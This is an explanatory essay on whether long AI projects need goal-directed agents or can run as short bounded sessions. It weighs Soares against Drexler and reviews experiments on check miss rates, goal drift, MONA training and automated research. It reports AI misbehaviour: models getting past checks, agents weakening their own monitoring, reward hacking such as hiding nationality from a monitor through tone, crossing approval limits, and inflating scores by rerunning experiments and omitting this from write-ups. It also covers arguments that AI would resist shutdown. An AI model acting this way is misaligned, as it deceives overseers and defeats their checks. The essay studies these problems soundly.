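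In METR's repeated runs, Zhao found no clear evidence for any model that the risk of failure falls as a task goes on. For five leading models in METR's older data, the results pointed to a rising risk. But in the newer data that finding disappears if Zhao keeps only the tasks on which METR timed people. It depends throughout on assumptions that the data can't confirm, such as that a four-hour task behaves like the first four hours of a longer one. The estimated risk could also rise only because difficulty for an AI grows faster than the time a person needs. Someone dividing up a project would want to know how risk changes within a single task, and settling that would take experiments that stop the same task at several lengths. For now, the argument that fresh sessions keep restarting at the riskiest part has little support.

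### Tasks that fail every time

The retries in the 2,000-hour project work only if a second attempt has a fresh chance of success, and often it doesn't. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5, whose horizon is a little over two hours, succeeded every time at about a third, failed every time at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Across all of METR's data, 83% of the sets of runs on a single task either all succeeded or all failed, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent, a figure that Zhao takes from Nguyen and Fithian.

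Suppose that half the failures in the project, 40 of the 500 tasks, come from tasks that the system can never do. Retrying these tasks does harm, because a loop that retries until the check passes can end on them only when the check misses a fault. All 40 would therefore finish with hidden errors, no matter how good the check was.

The fix is to limit the retries. If the scaffold stops after three attempts and hands the task to a person, a check that misses 1% of bad results lets one through on about 3% of the impossible tasks, or roughly one of the 40. People then do the other 39, which takes about 155 hours of expert work. That is reasonable if the impossible tasks are reports and forms, but much less so if they include the ledger that the rest of the bank's software depends on. Trying a different model or dividing the task differently may work where repetition doesn't.

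Voting between copies of a model, which Meyerson and colleagues used to get through a million moves of the Towers of Hanoi, has the same weakness. If a model reliably gets something wrong, the copies that get it wrong will outvote any that get it right.

### How much real checks miss

Nobody has directly measured the miss rate of a long project's checks, but several signs suggest that automatic tests miss far more than 1%. METR reports that AI agents score substantially lower when people judge their work as a whole than when tests do. It has also found that many code changes that pass the tests of SWE-bench, a standard set of software repairs, would not get into the real project. Some of those changes may work but break a house rule on style. Others will be like the dinar error in the bank's ledger, which passed the tests on both pieces.

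A more worrying reason to expect checks to miss faults is that a system may look for ways past them, as GPT-5.6 Sol did. Its 11.3-hour and 270-hour figures describe the same runs, the first with a check that catches the detected cheats and the second with a check that lets them all through. Ord's formula assumes that faults are accidents unrelated to the check. But a system that is trying to get past the check produces the kind of faults the check is worst at finding, and each retry gives it another chance. A checking session can guard against this only if the working session can't see or touch the tests.

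Results look worse on real work than on benchmarks. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) gave six models real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, including the two models at the top of its own index of benchmark scores. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compares projections in the style of METR's chart with what OpenAI and Google report about AI use in their own work. At 80% success, the projected horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's. These projections are based on general benchmark scores rather than METR's own measurements, and messy company tasks may include some that nobody could do. But if a horizon of 16 hours shrank to half an hour on real work, the total hazard of the 2,000-hour project would rise from 87 faults to about 2,770,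 and checks that missed 1% would leave about 28 of them in the finished work.

A single success rate also leaves out differences that matter to a planner. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) reports separate results for consistency (whether repeated runs agree), robustness (whether small changes in the setting break the agent) and predictability (whether anyone can tell in advance when it will fail). Predictability would be especially useful for bounded services, because if sessions flagged doubtful results, people could spend their 300 hours of checking on the 100 doubtful tasks instead of half an hour on every task. The paper lists reliability over long horizons and with lasting memory as questions for future research.

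Adding more checks helps less when they tend to miss the same errors. Two independent checks that each miss 10% of errors would together miss 1%, but copies of one model aren't independent. If the second check misses half of the errors the first one missed, the pair misses 5%, and fewer than one in a hundred of the 2,000-hour projects finishes with no uncaught errors. Checks of different kinds, such as a compiler, a test suite and a person who uses the product, are less likely to miss the same errors. The Fermat proof went as well as it did because Lean practically never accepts a wrong step.

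The harm a hidden error does depends on the project. Most large software runs despite many faults, and a bank can correct a wrong statement a month later. In a drug program, a wrong choice of target can waste all the work that follows, and by the time the error shows up in phase 2, a retry would mean starting over.

Some work can barely be checked. Newsroom America reports that in METR's November tests, models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, which suggests they would be unreliable checkers too. A company's choice of price is also hard to check, because sales depend on so many other things.

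## Where the goal is kept over time

Checks compare results with a goal, so in a project that lasts years they help only if the goal stays steady from one session to the next. In the planning loop, people write the goal down and each session reads it. The strongest argument against bounded services is that a written goal isn't enough, because only a system that wants the outcome will get past every obstacle.

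### Soares's argument

Nate Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, uses "want" in what he calls "the behaviorist sense". A system wants an outcome if it brings the outcome about from many starting points and past many kinds of obstacle, whether or not it feels anything. People don't think an ordinary blender wants to blend apples, but they might reasonably start talking about the goals of one that spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. A chess program already wants checkmate in this sense, because it reaches checkmate however its opponent plays.

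The argument has five steps:

1. Long projects run into obstacles that nobody foresaw.
2. To finish such projects reliably, a system has to get round each obstacle and then head for the same target again. If every obstacle sent it after something new, it would seldom arrive.
3. Heading for the same target whatever happens is wanting, in the behaviorist sense. An AI system that can do long projects is therefore one that wants things.
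4. What it wants may differ from what its developers trained it to do or what its users asked for.
5. When people try to shut it down, it will treat them as one more obstacle.

Soares supports the fourth step with the example of human evolution. Evolution in effect trained people to leave descendants, but people came to want good meals, warm nights and friends who admire them. Those wants reliably led to descendants until people invented birth control.

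Soares applied similar reasoning to Drexler in an earlier essay, *On how various plans miss the hard bits of the alignment challenge* (2022). The essay contains imaginary dialogues with other researchers, and Soares warns that he has probably misunderstood some of them. His imaginary Drexler recommends splitting AI into separate services that each help with part of a hard problem and have no goals about the future. Soares replies that the split will either "fail to capture the heart of intelligence", making the services irrelevant, or put enough AGI into one of them to bring back the whole problem of aligning it (making its goals match what people want).

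Suppose the compounds in family B stall in year three of the lung drug program. If no service can work out how to continue, the program ends. If one service can, and does so whenever something goes wrong, Soares would conclude that the company has built a unified agent and called it a service.

He also expects undivided systems to become dangerous before people working with services can do anything about it. That objection is about who builds what first, and it could be right even if services could do everything an agent can.

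### Where the argument could fail

Something has to keep returning to the goal, but it doesn't have to be one AI system. When family B stalls, the planning loop as a whole returns to the goal of a pill that slows lung scarring. By Soares's definition, the loop therefore wants the pill, even if no single session does.

In the comments under Soares's 2023 essay, one person described AI agents that human-built software keeps redirecting, much as a manager with long-term aims redirects a short-sighted employee. Another answered that such a system would be very safe but would still count as wanting things. If it does count, a system can want things without resisting shutdown, since people can rewrite its goal between sessions. If it doesn't, a long project doesn't need a system that wants things. Either way, Soares still needs to explain why the wanting would end up inside one AI system. Human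 organizations give some cause for worry, because companies made up of replaceable employees often resist closure.

A different commenter asked why a language model that works for longer should change anyone's mind more than an autopilot that flies for longer and in more situations. Assembly lines and industrial control systems also carry out long processes without wanting anything, so length alone doesn't require wanting. But these examples help Drexler less than they seem to, because Soares is talking about surprises, and an autopilot corrects for gusts that its engineers foresaw. The commenter also concluded that the impressive things language models do must be easier than they look, and predicted that an AI system able to trade reliably on its own behalf would want things.

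Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, agreed that more powerful systems will probably want more in the behaviorist sense, but thought Soares had overstated the link between wanting and long tasks. Soares had cited writing a long series of novels with plenty of foreshadowing as one task that AI did badly. Christiano replied that a writer could decide what will happen, write it down, and then foreshadow it. The note is a handover record containing the goal, so whoever writes chapter three doesn't need a lasting desire to reach chapter sixty. Novels are an easy case, though, because outside events don't interfere with the plot.

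Soares and Yudkowsky make a similar argument in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. *Computers Don't Want* (2025), a post about the book on the blog Computational Complexity, grants that an AI system that wanted to destroy humanity could do it, but asks whether people should reason about AI as though it had preferences.

Splitting a project among bounded services could still leave them unable to finish it, probably depending on how often surprises come. In a drug program, surprises tend to be weeks apart, so a committee has time to respond to each one. In Cursor's browser project, changes came too fast for people to respond to every problem, so the root planner held the goal instead. This is a mild version of what Soares predicted, that a service would become something like an agent because people were too slow.

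Drexler's position is compatible with one service being extremely capable. He claims that a system doesn't acquire a goal just by being capable, so the dispute is about where an AI system's goals come from.

### Drexler's account of where goals come from

Drexler (2025), in *Why AI Systems Don't Want Anything*, also begins with evolution. Animals that failed to keep themselves alive left no descendants, so everything an animal can do evolved to serve survival. AI developers choose parameters, designs and training methods by how well the resulting system performs a task, not by whether it preserves itself. Drexler thinks this is closer to breeding farm animals than to evolution in the wild. He argues that it usually produces "responsive agency", in which a system applies its intelligence when somebody gives it a task or role. Such a system can reason about goals, including survival, without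 acting on them.

Drexler accepts that long projects need continuity of knowledge, but not a continuing self. In what he calls fleet learning, many copies of a system send back what they have encountered, and all receive the same updated parameters. A drug company could work this way for ten years. Each later copy would benefit from the liver result in year two, and none would need to last more than an afternoon. He also doesn't see resistance to correction as a problem when the plans include their own revision.

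Bostrom's argument that AI systems would seek resources and protect themselves assumes that they pursue final goals. Drexler points out that many people who repeat the argument leave out this condition. This is a fair criticism of them, but Soares doesn't rely on survival drives. He claims that whatever succeeds at long projects will behave as if it had a goal, however it came about.

In a footnote that comes closer to Soares's point, Drexler concedes that goal-directed and even self-preserving behavior can arise through reinforcement learning, imitation of people in the training text, designs that maintain a goal, or economic pressure. He calls this "contingent agency" and thinks developers can deal with it through training, design and governance. He also argues that training a system to win a game doesn't train it to want to play often, or at all. That seems right for a game that ends in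 an hour, but it is less reassuring for a system rewarded for completing long projects, since anything that stops a project early also reduces the reward.

### What training on long tasks rewards

Reinforcement learning adjusts a model's parameters so that behavior which earned a high reward becomes more likely. Developers now use it on long tasks, such as the command-line work in *T1* (2026). The reward for an early step in a long task may come much later, so ordinary reinforcement learning scores each step by adding up what follows:

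score of a step = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the step itself, r₁ is the reward for the next step, and so on. The number γ, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less.

A model can learn to plan because a step that brings no immediate reward can still get a high score if it leads to a large reward fifty steps later. In the same way, it can learn to get around a test, hold on to permissions it might need, or avoid interruptions, if doing so raised the final reward during training. These habits help with almost any task, so training could keep strengthening them even as the stated goal changes from one task to the next.

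Ending the session doesn't solve this, because the model's parameters keep whatever tendencies the long training left in them. A ten-minute session would have no plan for year eight, but it might still go past its spending limit to finish this afternoon's order of compounds. On the other hand, training with many different goals also rewards a model for finding its goal in the prompt, which is what a bounded service should do. It isn't clear which effect is stronger. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that agents on routine tasks had weakened their own monitoring, and offered over-persistence as one explanation.

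*Foom & Doom 2*, an essay on the difficulty of alignment, argues that learning to predict text is safer than reinforcement learning, and that many of the reasons to feel comfortable with current language models apply less over time. If so, Drexler's account of the default describes earlier models better than later ones.

Memory also affects what a model learns from long tasks. In one training campaign described in *T1*, the scaffold requested summaries that were too long for the available space, and 98.3% of attempts at a full summary failed. The agents kept only a short fragment of their history and repeated earlier work, and the average run grew from 22 turns to 30. Training still produced rewards despite these failures. A model trained this way learns to cope with lost memory as well as to do the task. If the lost history included limits on what the agent could do, the model would presumably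 learn to work without those limits too.

### Training with a judge's foresight

*MONA* stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval", a training method from Google DeepMind. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, cut off the rewards from later steps and replace them with a judge's opinion:

score of a step = r₀ + a

Here a is the judge's estimate of how much the step will help later. The model can still learn far-sighted moves, but only those that look far-sighted to the judge. It gains nothing from a hidden scheme that is rewarded twenty steps later, because that reward never reaches the earlier step. The senior author, Rohin Shah, was sceptical of Drexler's services.

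The method targets multi-step reward hacking, in which a model earns a high reward through an unwanted strategy that takes at least two steps. The researchers compared it with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small settings and gave both methods the same feedback on each step.

In the first setting, a Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. One reward depended on whether the tests were valid and correct, and another on how many tests the code passed. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but trivial tests, which made the second reward easy to get. Its measured reward rose, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA earned less measured reward but wrote better code.

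In the second setting, the model rewrote a loan application to remove the applicant's nationality, then decided on the loan from the rewritten text alone. The researchers built the data so that the right answer always matched nationality, but matched the applicant's cash flow only 70% of the time. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The ordinarily trained model evaded the monitor by conveying nationality through its tone. For a Welsh teacher with an income of $61,468 and expenses of $61,113, it wrote approvingly of a low debt-to-income ratio. For an English teacher with identical figures, it wrote with concern about how little income was left over. Its later decisions relied on such hints. The MONA model did about as well as possible without knowing nationality, and its decisions didn't change when the researchers swapped the nationalities.

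The third setting was a simple grid where the agent's task was to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Agents that optimized over many steps learned to block the camera with one box and then push both boxes in for a double reward, but the MONA agent didn't. When the researchers added random errors to the judge's estimates, they could usually still find a configuration that completed the task without cheating, though the agent sometimes had to look more than one step ahead.

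The judge's opinion must not depend on what the step actually leads to. When the researchers also tried basing approval in the loan setting on a simulation, in which a frozen copy of the model finished the task and they scored the result, the hidden nationality signals came back. Long projects fit this restriction fairly well. A drug company, for example, can't wait ten years for a trial result before it rewards a planning session, so it would have to rely on somebody's judgment anyway. Farquhar and colleagues suggest that judgments made during training could be slow and expensive, and could even come from prediction markets or whole research projects.

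MONA does reduce performance, because by design the model can't learn a good strategy that the judge fails to appreciate. In AlphaGo's second Go game against Lee Sedol in 2016, experts took the program's Move 37 for a blunder and later recognized it as brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues say a MONA agent would have found the move difficult or impossible to learn. In the drug program, the equivalent might be a good target that every reviewer thinks is a waste of money.

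The MONA paper doesn't recommend the method for current systems and suggests that developers monitor those systems more closely first. MONA also doesn't stop a model from cheating within a single step or making a plan look better than it is, and a persuasive bad plan is a serious danger in the planning loop too. Both experiments with language models had only two steps, so they show how the method works but not whether it would work over a project with thousands of steps. Still, MONA suggests that a model could learn to make good long-term plans without being rewarded for carrying them out.

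### Goal drift in a trading simulation

If long tasks gave today's models strong, lasting goals, the models should stay on target during long runs. Several experiments have tested for goal drift, in which a model moves away from its original goal. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, put four models in charge of a simulated investment fund. The system prompt, the standing instructions at the start of the context, gave the agent one goal, such as minimizing the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. Each stock offered either low emissions or high profits, so the agent had to choose between them.

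The researchers then applied pressure for up to 30 simulated quarters. The agents read news about competitors doing well, emails of complaint from the fund's investors, and technical questions meant to distract them. If an agent changed its goal, it received news articles praising the change. None of the messages directly told the agents to change their goal. The most effective emails appealed to the agents' helpfulness, for example by mentioning the needs of pension funds.

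The drift score is the share of money that an agent put into the right stocks in an undisturbed run, minus the share it put there under pressure. An agent that falls from 80% to 60% scores 0.2. When the prompt simply stated a profit goal, the four models scored between 0.51 and 0.93. With an emissions goal, they scored between 0.25 and 0.37. Adding a reminder that this was the agent's only goal removed nearly all of the drift.

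The reminder was less effective when the agent had to change course. In these runs, it first pursued profit as a means to an end and then had to return to cutting emissions. Most models drifted more the longer they had spent on profit. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best and never bought the wrong stocks in 240 runs, even after a profit phase of more than 90,000 tokens, though in the hardest condition it sometimes failed to sell a few old ones. Across the models, failing to sell old holdings was a bigger problem than buying new ones that didn't fit the goal. When a company changes its strategy, its agents might similarly leave old commitments in place.

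Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause of the drift. Filling the context with one repeated token, to the same length as the real history, produced much less drift, so the distance from the original instruction probably wasn't the main problem. When they kept the messages to the agent but replaced its replies with random text, drift grew as the examples accumulated. They concluded that agents mostly copy the pattern of their earlier behavior, but called the evidence only suggestive because many of the correlations weren't statistically significant.

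If that explanation is right, it favors bounded services. A fresh session has no earlier behavior of its own to copy.

### Drift passed on through the record

Fresh sessions do have the record of what earlier sessions did, though. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) repeated the trading test with newer models, none of which drifted noticeably in 30 quarters of direct pressure. The researchers then let an older, weaker model, GPT-4o mini, drift for 30 quarters and had the newer models take over for ten more, with the original goal still in the system prompt. In a separate test, each model worked towards profit for 15 quarters before the researchers changed the system prompt to the opposite goal.

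| Model | After taking over from a drifting agent | After a reversal of its own goal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini | Returns to the original goal | Switches at once |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reasoning version | Usually identifies the goal, pursues it poorly | Switches at once |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, reasoning version | Usually identifies the goal, pursues it poorly | Mostly switches |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, standard version | Adopts the drift | Switches at once |
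| Claude Sonnet 4.5, standard version | Tends to adopt some drift | Keeps the old goal |
| Qwen3-235B | Adopts the drift | Keeps the old goal |

The results partly support Soares, because the newer models were steadier and could also do longer tasks. But the two GPT models held their goal under pressure and dropped it as soon as somebody with authority changed the prompt. Drexler would want a system like this, which pursues a goal firmly without being attached to it. However, the simulation didn't reward the models for keeping an old goal, so it can't show how training on long tasks would affect them.

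The results suggest that putting the goal at the top of each session is not enough. In the takeover test the goal was there, but several models followed the record instead. In a harder version, where the earlier agent had switched goals partway through, only GPT-5.1 consistently got back to the right portfolio within ten quarters. Most of the others identified the goal and invested new money correctly but kept the old stocks.

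The setting also matters. In a simulated emergency room, where the agents had to put insured patients ahead of uninsured ones, most models recovered well from another agent's drift. Menon and colleagues suspect that sorting a queue leaves less room for confusion than running a portfolio. Their models also received the earlier agent's full transcript, whereas a handover record is usually much shorter. The experiments don't show whether a shorter record would pass on less of the drift, or pass on the drifted conclusions without the history needed to trace them.

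After eighteen months of work on family B, sessions in the drug program may start to treat continuing that work as the goal, and their notes will contain many reasons to continue. A new session could read the committee's goal and still follow the notes. As a precaution, another session could make a recommendation from only the goal and the raw data, which could then be compared with the recommendation of the session that read the notes.

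### Pressure in the files

A project's own files can also lead agents away from their instructions. In *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026) gave three models twelve coding tasks in a row under one standing rule. The rule forced a choice between two values, for instance by requiring the agent to write passwords directly into the code to make testing more convenient. In some runs, the code contained comments arguing against the rule, ranging from a colleague's friendly tip to a warning about legal penalties.

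GPT-5 mini had a rule that put speed ahead of repeated security checks. With the comments in place, it never broke the rule at the start but broke it in every run by the ninth task. Both it and Claude Haiku 4.5 broke their rules much more often when the comments supported security or privacy than when they opposed them. Grok Code Fast 1 was the exception, and under pressure it exported users' personal records without anonymizing them.

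An agent that drops instructions it disapproves of isn't keeping to the goal it was given, even if a bank might be glad that its agents won't put passwords in the code. Anybody who can edit the files could exploit this tendency. The rule stayed in the system prompt throughout, so the agents hadn't lost it. Violations tended to rise as the session went on, which suggests that shorter sessions would help. But fresh sessions would still open the same files and read the same comments, and Saebo and colleagues did too little causal analysis to show how much a restart would help.

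### Goals and limits lost in summaries

The goal can also get lost when a scaffold summarizes a long run. *Facts as First Class Objects* (2026) describes a test with 20 project decisions, each mentioned once in conversation. For example, the client had vetoed a database called Redis after an incident, and the system was to retry a failed operation seven times, not three. After three rounds of summarizing, the model had lost 53% of the decisions. It used the ordinary defaults instead, without reporting any uncertainty. If each round lost the same share, fewer than one decision in ten would survive ten rounds.

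The limits on a goal seem especially easy to lose. Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, tested five models on ordinary office and engineering tasks that they could complete without breaking any rules. In one task, an agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a failing service, but needed the release owner's approval before restoring it. Agents given a summary that kept the goal but left out the approval rule often restored the old version without approval.

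Across ten such tasks, agents with the limits missing crossed them in 62% of runs. When the researchers restored the limits and changed nothing else, agents never crossed them in 250 runs. Summarizing alone did not cause violations, since agents whose summaries kept the limits also never crossed them. In an earlier set of six tasks, agents with every limit in view still crossed a limit in 9% of runs when the tools allowed it. No agent crossed a limit in any condition when the forbidden action was unavailable, so a limit in the prompt does not replace a limit on permissions.

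Ying and colleagues removed the limits deliberately, so their figures don't show how often an ordinary summary loses them. In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) had language models write the summaries. An agent had a standing rule, such as never emailing anyone outside the company, did some routine work, and then received a request that would break the rule. None of the seven models broke the rule when they could see it. After one summary, they broke it 30% of the time on average, ranging from 0% for one model to 59% for two others. Chen tightly capped the summaries' length, and summaries lost fewer rules when the cap was looser.

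Chen also re-inserted the rule after each summary, using about 47 tokens, and the violation rate returned to 0%. This is much easier than building a system that never forgets. It works for a persistent agent as well as for a series of fresh sessions, so it doesn't by itself favor bounded services. But an agent that needs somebody else to restore its goal every few hours is not carrying that goal through the project in the way Soares describes.

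Rules that models had learned in training, such as not revealing a customer's social security number, survived summaries best. A company's own rules decayed about eight times as much. So the goals a model keeps without help are mostly those its developer trained into it, and a drug company can't easily inspect or change them. The company's own goal lasts only as long as the scaffold keeps supplying it. This is inconvenient, but it lets the committee change the goal by editing a page.

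Somebody has to keep that page up to date and add limits that nobody thought of in year one. If the committee decides to stop testing on one animal species and nobody edits the page, every later session will follow the old rule.

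## Deciding what to do next in research

Research results can also make the goal out of date. In the early 1990s, Pfizer tested a compound, sildenafil, as a treatment for angina, the chest pain that comes from poor blood flow to the heart. It did little for angina, but some of the men in early trials reported erections. Pfizer ran new trials of the drug as a treatment for erectile dysfunction and began selling it as Viagra in 1998. Pfizer couldn't have planned the new trials at the start, because the reason for them came from the early trials.

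### Choices that depend on the last result

Researchers want questions that they can answer with the money and methods they have, and whose answers will change what happens next. In the lung drug program, "What causes scarring?" is too broad. "Does blocking this protein slow scarring in tissue from patients?" might take a few months to answer, and a clear no would save the company $3 million. The planning loop seems fairly well suited to choosing such questions.

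Surprising results are harder to deal with. A strange measurement may come from a faulty machine, chance, a known effect, or something new, and each possibility calls for a different next experiment. Most surprises turn out to be mistakes, so a laboratory that followed up all of them would get little else done. A session assigned to analyze sildenafil's effect on angina would probably have listed erections, correctly, as a side effect without suggesting a new use for the drug. The company could ask every session to report anything odd and suggest what use it might have, but someone would then have to judge a growing number of reports, nearly all of them worthless.

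Whether to drop a line of work depends on how good the tests were as well as on their results. A test's power is the chance that it detects an effect that is really there. Suppose a chemist gives an idea a one-in-three chance of working and runs a small test, with a power of 20% and the usual 5% chance of a false positive, that finds nothing. The test would find nothing 80% of the time if the idea works and 95% of the time if it doesn't, so this result lowers the chance that the idea works only from 33% to 30%. If the test had a power of 80%, the same result would have lowered the chance to just under 10%, and the chemist could reasonably move on.

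Epoch AI has tried to list everything that goes into AI research at a leading company. Its first version has six categories and over sixty tasks, each rated from 0 to 5 for how far current AI automates it. A list like this helps people see which tasks bounded services can take over. But a project's results determine the order in which it needs those tasks and how often it must return to each.

### Ruthenis and Kokotajlo

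In early 2025 Thane Ruthenis, an independent alignment researcher, and Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who forecasts AI progress, argued online about whether language models would automate AI research. Ruthenis expected models to become increasingly useful as tools and to automate some parts of the work, such as building simple apps and optimizing a defined measure. He thought full automation would fail at "staying on-track across large inferential distances".

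Inferential distance is roughly the number of reasoning steps between what a model knows from training and the point the work has reached. At the start of a drug program, a model can describe everything in terms it learned from textbooks. By year three, the work involves the program's own compounds, judgments about which assay to trust, and explanations ruled out for reasons that aren't in any textbook. Each new decision depends on several of these at once.

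Kokotajlo agreed that this ability, which he called general-purpose long-horizon agency, mattered most, but he disagreed about the trend. He thought models had probably been improving at it for several years and would continue to, especially as developers trained them on many varied tasks and skills carried over between them. Ruthenis expected some skills to carry over, but he thought the resulting agents would have a fixed horizon that developers could extend only slightly, using steeply growing amounts of computing. As evidence, he pointed to reasoning models. He would have expected them to learn a compact method of reasoning that worked at any length, but each seemed to have a limit that only a larger training effort could raise.

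Kokotajlo has been closer to the measured trend than Ruthenis. Time horizons have grown from about an hour to beyond what METR can measure reliably, and agents have built much more than simple apps. But the dispute isn't settled, because METR's horizons come mostly from tasks that software can score, and Ruthenis was talking about all of research.

Another participant, also doubtful about language models, suggested that length isn't the real difficulty. Some long tasks are "tag-team-able", meaning that an employer could fire Alice halfway through, hire Bob, a capable stranger, and have him carry on smoothly after briefly reading her notes. The participant expected future models to manage these tasks but to struggle with ones that depend on a lot of interconnected knowledge specific to one project, because that knowledge isn't on the internet and has to fit into the context window.

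A tag-team-able project is almost exactly one that bounded services can carry out. Ruthenis added that a worker may not know a task is tag-team-able while working on it. Someone still has to decide at every step what to keep and what to throw away, and that may require the understanding that a handover was supposed to make unnecessary. The reply was that skill at tag-team-able tasks might already be enough to speed up AI research significantly.

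### Six days on an unpublished question

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested how well agents make these choices. They took research questions from two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but were not yet public, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. One question was about the personas that language models adopt and how well people can control them. The other asked how to detect when the tables of data a model receives no longer resemble the data it started from. Each agent ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 of model usage and a separate computing budget. It could also use the open web and start helper agents. The original authors graded the results on the conference's six-point scale.

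The agents did all the engineering without help. They read the literature, repaired rented machines that kept crashing, and ran hundreds of experiments. The reviewers, who had written the original papers, found the agents' opening hypotheses reasonable and close to their own early ideas. But they scored the finished papers 2 and 1 out of 6, both clear rejections.

The agents went wrong when they had to respond to results. The agent with the personas question had planned about 42 hours of exploration across three methods, but it settled on the first after five hours and some encouraging results. The agent with the detection question rejected six approaches within fourteen hours, using small tests on artificially altered data. It then wrote a paper arguing that no such detector could exist. Viet Nguyen, one of the human authors, called this "a huge leap".

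Kirgis and colleagues call the tests underpowered but don't estimate their power. If each of the six ideas had a one-in-three chance of working and got one test with 20% power, the earlier arithmetic about weak tests gives about an 88% chance that at least one idea worked, even after all six tests had failed. This treats the ideas as independent, which they probably weren't, but even so the agent had little reason to give up on all six.

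The agents chose a direction too quickly and then stuck to it for too long. Each could send drafts to a reviewing session that saw only the paper itself and a conference review form. In fifteen rounds of revision, this reviewer never accepted a draft. The agents responded by narrowing their claims and adding caveats. David Africa, a co-author of the personas paper, noticed that one agent's hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one." Both runs ended with more than half of the model budget unspent.

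Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection question with GPT-5.6 Sol on OpenAI's own scaffold, to check whether their own scaffold had caused the earlier problems. Sol made the opposite mistake with money and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days. It spent most of that testing hypotheses and had only a few hundred dollars left for writing the paper. It did find a real dataset to work with, but otherwise its paper had much the same faults.

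This experiment was structured more like a trial of a unified agent than of Drexler's loop. One orchestrating agent worked on the question for six days and chose every next step without anyone's approval. In Drexler's loop, a committee of experts would have seen the plan at hour five. The AI critics' reviews would have helped the committee, because they raised many of the same objections as the human authors. But the reviews buried the serious objections among minor ones, so the committee would have needed to tell them apart.

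People could therefore have judged when to change direction, though this would have taken some expert time. It is less clear where better ideas would have come from. The loop calls for new proposals from fresh sessions, which haven't spent days defending the old direction. The agents could have done the same by starting helpers with no knowledge of the failed approaches, but they rarely used helpers to start again. Nobody has tested whether doing so would have helped.

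The experiment also gives weak evidence about the effect of lost context. A fault in the scaffold crashed the session 14 times in one run and five times in the other, and after each crash the agent restarted from its project files and a short note. Kirgis and colleagues saw no difference in quality between the runs, although the paper from the run with 14 crashes scored a point lower. If lost context had been the main problem, the gap would probably have been bigger, but there were only two runs, and they were on different questions.

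Two papers are a small sample. The reviewers knew that the papers came from AI, and they had their own ideas about how to answer the questions. The agents had to submit a paper and could not report that they had nothing worth publishing. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself at a runaway pace. They couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model at the time, Fable 5, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its abilities in this kind of research. Stronger models have come out since.

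### Inventing a training method

Epoch AI asked its agents, GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5, to invent a new technique for post-training, the further training a model gets after it has learned to predict text (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). Software could score the results. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialized chips and no internet access. Epoch compared their gains over a strong baseline with those from Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a recent human-designed method in which a model teaches itself from its earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the SDPO paper.

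On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's gain. Its method also slowed training, and at similar training times it achieved 15% of SDPO's gain. Even that seems to have come from copying methods Sol already knew. Fable 5's technique didn't improve performance.

When their results were disappointing, both models then reran nearly identical training runs so that some would score higher by luck. The transcripts show that both knew this would inflate the scores, and Fable 5 even noted that it had no other reason for repeating the runs. Sol's write-up left out the repeats altogether, while the one from Fable 5 gave them only a brief mention. If a session like this reported to a planning committee, the committee would get a false result just when it had to decide whether to continue.

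Kirgis and colleagues found no significant cheating of this kind, and their agents tended to give up attractive claims in favor of negative findings. One possible reason for the difference is that Epoch's agents were trying to raise a number, while Kirgis's agents had to persuade a reader. The number made the work easier to check, but the agents could also game it.

Newer models came out before Epoch had finished, and their training data probably included SDPO. GPT-6 Astra got the best score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without mentioning where the method came from. Fable 5.1 also tried to build SDPO but dropped it after several negative experiments. Neither matched the original, nor did Fable 5 when Epoch gave it the text of the paper.

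Fable 5.1's result suggests that good notes may not be enough. The model knew of a method that works, but after some failures it misjudged whether the fault lay in the method or in its own version of it. Similarly, a later session in the lung drug program could read in the files that family A is promising if the samples stay dry, yet give up on it after one bad batch.

### What OpenAI's researchers hand over

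AI companies already use agents for a great deal of research, but people make the larger choices. In September, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had an automated "research intern", meaning a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and judged which ideas and results to pursue. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

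In November, a second report with the same main title, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), estimated how often agents finish the tasks that researchers give them. These are the figures in EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026):

| Task | Period in 2026 | Finished without human help |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | March | 23% |
| 2 to 4 hours of human work | October | 46% |
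| 4 to 8 hours of human work | March | 13% |
| 4 to 8 hours of human work | October | 35% |
| Watching training runs for problems | August to mid-October | 79% |
| Writing code that runs models for users | August to mid-October | 25% |

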